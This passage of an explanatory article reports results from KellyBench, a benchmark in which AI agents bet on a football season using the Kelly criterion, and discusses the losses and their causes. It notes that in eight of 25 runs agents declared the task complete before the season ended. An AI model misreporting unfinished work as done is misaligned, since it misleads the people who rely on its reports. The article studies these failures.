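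Predicting matches well is not enough to make money. An agent also has to find bets where the odds are too generous and decide how much to risk. The usual guide is the Kelly criterion, which gives the share of its money to stake:

share = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per pound staked if the bet wins. If the agent estimates a 40% chance of winning and the bookmaker offers £2 of profit per pound, the formula gives a stake of 10% of the agent's money. But if the true chance is 33%, the agent stakes a tenth of its money each time on a bet that loses an average of a penny per pound staked. Experienced bettors often stake only a fraction of the formula's amount to protect themselves from such errors.

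Each model played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit. Beating bookmakers is difficult for people too, and the odds included a bookmakers' margin of about 5.3%. But the rules required only one bet per matchday and allowed bets of a penny, so an agent that bet a penny each matchday would have finished ahead of every model's average. One GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets after concluding that it had no advantage.

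Many of the failures were in carrying out a plan over a long period. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for the Kelly criterion but never managed to use it when betting, and later accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on one match. In eight of the 25 runs, the agent declared the task complete before the season ended. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that its statistical model's recommendations about a newly promoted team were implausible, but followed them anyway. These failures resemble the result of *h1*, where a model could solve individual problems but often failed when it had to connect them.

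Runs in which the agent kept updating its statistical model and strategy lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for those that never adapted. The stronger models adapted more often, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

The simulation has weaknesses as a test of transfer. All the runs covered the same season, so a few lucky results could affect the ranking. Some models also had prior knowledge of how the season ended. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of one match before betting on it, but then followed its statistical model as instructed. This knowledge should have made winning easier, so it can't explain the losses. The models date from early 2026, and General Reasoning has since updated its public leaderboard.

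Taylor and Taylor, who lead General Reasoning, blame the industry's focus on coding and other procedural tasks, which usually have few acceptable solutions and give a model little practice at choosing between strategies. Their company runs a platform for practice environments, so it would benefit if developers agreed. Developers could test the explanation with *KellyBench*, which includes three earlier seasons for training. They could train one copy of a model on those seasons and another on short exercises, using the same amount of computing, and compare their results on the 2023–24 season.
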